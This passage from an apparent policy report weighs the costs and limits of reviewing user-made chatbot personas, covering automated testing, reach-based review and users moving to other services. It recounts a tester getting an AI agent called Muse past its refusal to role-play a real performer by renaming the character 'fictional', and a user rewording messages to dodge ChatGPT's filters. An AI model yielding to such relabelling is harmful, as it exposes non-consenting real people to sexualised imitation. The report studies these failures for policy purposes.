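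Moderators' wages would soon exceed that. Suppose 5% of the personas break a rule and the test catches them all, but the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable replies. About 12% of the acceptable personas would fail, and moderators would have 1.6 million flags to check, 1.1 million of them false alarms. At five minutes each, the checks would take 136,000 hours and cost $2 million. Appeals from the creators of one in ten rejected personas would add about $60,000.

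The platform would also have to repeat the work, because a new model can change every persona's answers. Four full rounds a year would cost about $10 million, nearly as much as having people look at everything once. With a longer test of 299 prompts per persona, the software alone would cost about $24 million a round.

These wage figures assume $15 an hour and leave out training, translation, supervision and support for the reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the psychological strain of repeated exposure to harmful material.

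Meta or OpenAI could afford any of these costs. For Character.AI, a single round of human review would cost more than a third of the winning bid for the company, which was just over $32 million. Almost any company with ten million personas could afford an automated first pass, but only some could afford careful human review of all of them.

### Reviewing by reach

The alternative is to review a persona more thoroughly as it receives more chats or messages. Lee and Joseph found that 1.6% of the personas in their crawl accounted for over 80% of the chats. If chats were distributed the same way in a catalogue of ten million personas, the busiest 1.6% would number 160,000. A platform could feasibly give each of those half an hour of human review and a 299-prompt test.

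The table compares reviewing everything with this plan based on reach, in which software is assumed to read every definition first and send 1% of them to a person for a five-minute review.

| Plan for ten million personas | Staff hours | Cost of one round | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person looks at every persona for five minutes | 833,000 | $12.5 million | Every persona, briefly |
| Software tests every persona; people check flags and appeals | 140,000 | $2.5 million | Every persona, with five prompts |
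| Software reads every definition; people and long tests cover the busiest 1.6% | 88,000 | $1.7 million | About 80% of chats, closely |

Reviewing personas by reach is only moderately cheaper than testing them all automatically. Its main advantage is that moderators spend their time on widely used personas instead of on a million false alarms about personas that hardly anyone opens.

Reviewing personas only once they reach a popularity threshold has two weaknesses. The first is delay, since nobody looks closely at a persona until it is popular. A platform can reduce the delay by responding to growth, for example by reviewing a persona the same evening if it gains 500 chats in a day. The second is that a creator can stay below any threshold by publishing twenty copies of the same persona. The platform should therefore add up the chats across near-identical definitions, and across everything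 from one account.

Personas based on fictional worlds and celebrities in Lee and Joseph's sample had 22.3 billion chats in total, so even the fifth or so of a catalogue's traffic that goes to less popular personas can amount to billions of chats.

Reach measures exposure, and tests of custom GPTs and role-play sites suggest it is a poor guide to how a persona behaves. Some rules should also apply before a persona has an audience. A persona of a murdered girl wrongs her family at the first chat, and one that sexualises a child is unacceptable before anyone has opened it. To enforce those rules, the platform has to check every definition on publication, which fortunately takes fewer resources than the rest of review.

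### How much harm perfect review could remove

Even if a platform removed every risky persona without making a mistake, some violations would remain, because the base model also breaks rules when it plays harmless characters.

Let *b* be the base model's violation rate, the share of replies that break a rule whichever persona is speaking. Let *s* be the share of messages that go to risky personas, and *d* the extra violation rate that those personas add. The platform's overall rate is then b + sd. If it removes the risky personas and their users carry on with ordinary ones, the rate falls to b. Perfect review therefore removes at most this share of violations:

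sd / (b + sd)

Some users will find or make an equivalent persona instead. If a fraction *m* of the removed use moves this way, the gain shrinks to (1 − m) times that share. In the table, b is 2% and d is 20 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from any platform.

| Share of messages going to risky personas (s) | Violations removed if no use moves | If half moves | If 90% moves |
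|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 33% | 17% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 33% | 7% |

If the users stopped chatting altogether, the gain would be slightly larger (10% instead of 9% in the first row, and 73% instead of 67% in the last), because the ordinary violations in their chats would also disappear.

The platform could instead improve the model. Halving b from 2% to 1% would remove 45% of violations when risky personas get 1% of messages, but only 17% when they get 20%. On these numbers, and assuming no use moves elsewhere, perfect review removes more violations than halving b only when risky personas get more than 5% of messages. A platform can measure that share from its own logs, and should do so before hiring reviewers.

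Published tests suggest that personas often inherit a large share of their failures from the base model. GPT-4 broke the rules almost as often as the custom GPTs that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, so removing every creator's changes would have cut the failures by only about 5%.

Removing villains might do little even on role-play sites, where characters are more extreme. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the average unsafe rate was 65%, and villains were over 15 points above it. If villains received a fifth of the messages and their users switched to other characters, removing every villain would cut unsafe answers to those hard questions by roughly 6%. That reduction would be too small to justify deleting Scaramouche and most of the site's other favourites.

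Rules about identity are the exception because an ordinary persona hardly ever starts impersonating Molly Russell on its own. For that rule, b is therefore close to zero, and review can remove nearly all the violations. The formula also counts every violation equally, which is wrong for a rule like this one, since a platform might reasonably accept a thousand swear words to prevent one persona of a dead child.

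### Private copies and ordinary chats

All of this depends on m, which nobody has measured for personas. The removed use could go to at least four places, and the evidence on them varies in quality.

The easiest way around review is to make a private persona. A user who misses a removed character can write a similar one in minutes or paste in the old text. The copy won't appear in any public catalogue, so outsiders can't count how many exist. But each private copy has only one user. If a persona that played a cruel eating-disorder coach had 10,000 users, most of whom found it while browsing, few would rebuild it after its removal. Those who did would probably include the people at greatest risk, because they wanted it most.

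A user can also ask a general assistant to play the part without using a persona. Cole (2026), in *'No One Is Like This'*, describes how Vanniall, an adult performer, tested this with Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Fans had told her that they "practised" talking to her with chatbots. Posing as one of those fans, she asked Muse about herself and then asked it to play her at a convention.

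Muse agreed to a friendly meeting. When Vanniall said the character should never say no to anything, Muse refused because the role-play involved a real person. She suggested that it research what she would normally agree to, and it replied, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But it agreed to create a "fictional" woman identical to her, then went on to an explicit role-play in which the character welcomed every advance. The scene resembled a real incident in which a fan grabbed Vanniall and tried to pull her away. Cole (2026), in *'Way more terrifying than I expected'*, reports getting the same result in a second test.

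Reviewing definitions could not have prevented this, because there was no definition, creator or listing to review. Muse had applied the right rule twice before a change of label got around it. Two testers are too few to show how often such chats happen, but their results show that users could still get a persona of a real person even if every public one were removed.

Meta reviews some of what Muse does. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a component called Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. Meta gives conversation more latitude. According to 林承志's *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (2026), Meta's spokespeople told WIRED in October that adults may choose adult conversations with Muse, and that a private chat with an AI differs from promoting sexual services on a social network. Muse's terms require users to be 18 and ban intimate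 images made without consent. That ban doesn't obviously cover written role-play, though the terms also forbid violating other people's privacy.

The distinction between private and public personas is reasonable for most adult fiction. It works badly for personas of real people, because the person being imitated hasn't agreed to either kind.

Meta had faced a similar problem in 2025, when the Wall Street Journal tested the company's chatbots. Gizmodo reported that sexual role-play was available both from user-made personas that Meta had approved and from Meta's own assistant, Meta AI. Removing the user-made personas would still have left sexual role-play available through Meta AI.

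### Other platforms and local models

Most evidence on moves between services comes from people who had lost a companion they were attached to. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports interviews with people who had companions on ChatGPT. At least six had moved them elsewhere: two to Grok, one each to Claude, Gemini and Le Chat, and one to a model on their own computer. One said the companion on Grok "still says all the same things", though a little less poetically. Others doubted the relationship would survive the move.

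Some users hadn't needed to leave. One interviewee wrote "glow" in place of "love" to avoid setting off ChatGPT's safeguards.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) helps explain why moving seems natural to these users. Many thought of the companion as separate from the model and the company, and tried to carry it over with character descriptions, saved chats, prompts and stored memories. A character description is much the same as a persona definition, so these users were moving by hand the kind of material that a character card puts in one file.

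New Chinese rules on emotional manipulation and dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that ByteDance directed its users to another of its apps, one for building AI characters and stories. Some people uploaded their chat histories to other apps to revive their AI partners, while others uninstalled the apps in protest. Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, said the alternative wasn't the same.

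The article gives no numbers for either group, so it can't supply a value for m. It shows that the company itself may do some of the moving. That makes commercial sense, but it would defeat the purpose if the second app allowed the same conversations.

Not everyone moves to another app when one becomes more restrictive. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that some teenagers gave up Character.AI partly because it had become too censored. One, who had spent over ten hours a day on the app, wrote that it "lost its spark" after the developers banned violent content. Most of those who wanted to cut down gave other reasons, chiefly that they had realised how much of their lives it was taking up. These posts can't show whether the writers later tried a different app, but a restriction can evidently give someone already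 half-inclined to stop a reason to do so.

Users who switch to local models are the hardest for a platform to do anything about, because no company sees their chats. Local models are also the hardest option to set up, since users have to choose a model, install a program and own a reasonably powerful computer. Fewer people will probably switch to them than to another website.

The people in these studies don't represent casual users well. Someone who has talked to one companion for two years has far more reason to follow it than someone who tried a villain for ten minutes. But attached users also send more messages. If one user in ten moves, and those users sent half of the persona's messages, then m is 50%, not 10%.

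Where users move also matters. Wei and colleagues found unsafe rates from 39% to 80% on different platforms. If the new platform's violation rate exceeds the reviewed platform's by twice the reduction that review achieved, moving half of the use there cancels the whole benefit. The original platform's figures would still show an improvement, because they wouldn't include the harm on the new platform.

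### What happened when Reddit banned communities

Social media offers better measurements because researchers can follow public posts. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) studied Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful communities. More of their members than expected stopped using the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The Reddit communities they moved to didn't become noticeably more hateful.

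*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two communities, one for Donald Trump supporters and one for incels, that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer active users, posts and newcomers after the move, but the Trump community's posts showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

These results apply only partly to personas. A forum is worth little without its members, and a ban scatters them, but one user with a persona's text and a model can recreate it alone. Displacement should therefore be easier for personas. The fall in newcomers probably does transfer, because a persona removed from search can't attract people who weren't looking for it. The studies apply better to the Reddit and Discord groups where creators swap forbidden personas than to the private chats themselves. *Technically Love*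 (2026) lists a Reddit group called CharacterAIrunaways among the places where people discuss companion apps and complain about their filters.

Removal can also hurt people directly, which the formula leaves out. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 occasions, across 19 platforms, when companies changed or ended companions between February 2023 and May 2026. It compares the language of related Reddit communities before and after each one. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. The rise tended to be larger when users lost more of the relationship and, on several measures, when the company gave them less help with the transition.

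That finding needs some care because Do and colleagues included a change only if users had lost access completely or there was already evidence of a negative reaction. The list therefore leaves out changes that nobody minded. People who post on Reddit are also probably more attached than most, and losing one persona from a catalogue of millions usually matters less than losing a whole service. The finding still strengthens the case for letting users keep their old chats, and for warning them beforehand where that is safe.

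### The best case for review

A persona can harm thousands of people who would never have asked for it. Users had over 80,000 conversations with "Your Uncle", a Character.AI persona that advertised sexual aggression. Private copies would have led to that many conversations only if tens of thousands of people had each thought of the character and written it. One moderator could have prevented most of those conversations in five minutes, even if a determined minority had gone elsewhere.

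A public listing also introduces people to the idea, as well as supplying the text, and newcomers can see from a high chat count that many others are doing the same. A teenager who searches for diet advice might find a friendly "buddy" who is fasting too, which they wouldn't have come across in a blank chat box. Displacement is a problem mainly with people who already know what they want.

Identity rules depend on persona review more than any other rules do, because a filter that reads only the replies can't tell whose name and face the persona is using. The Muse tests show that users can still request a real person in an ordinary chat, but they have to ask each time, and the result isn't displayed where the person's family could find it.

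### What review can make worse

The most serious objection is that approval gives false assurance, leading people to trust a persona more than the check justifies. A parent who sees an "approved" badge has no reason to suspect that the check consisted of only five short prompts.

In the illustrative case where risky personas get 1% of messages, perfect review lowers the violation rate from 2.2% to 2%. If the badge then led people to send 10% more messages, the number of violations would return to its original level. When risky personas get 20% of messages, the rate falls from 6% to 2%, and message volume would have to triple to cancel the reduction. False assurance is therefore most dangerous when review prevents few violations. Whether badges have this effect on persona users is an open question, but a platform can avoid most of the risk by publishing a dated test result instead of a badge.

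Review also burdens small creators most. With the 2.5% error rate used earlier, someone with two acceptable personas has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in each round of five-prompt tests, and someone with ten has a 72% chance. A creator with a large following can complain publicly and may know someone at the company. A hobbyist whose persona has 373 chats will often give up or write something blander next time. Reviewing personas by reach spares most hobbyists this burden, provided the first check on every persona is narrow.

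Deleting personas can distract a company from problems in the underlying model. Removals are easy to count and look good in a report, but there is no such figure for how often the model agrees too readily with vulnerable users. Juneja and Lomidze tested two Character.AI personas that a reviewer would probably have approved. When simulated users announced a risky plan, 60.3% of the personas' supportive replies were harmful. A platform that publishes its removals should therefore also publish how often the personas it approved later break its rules.
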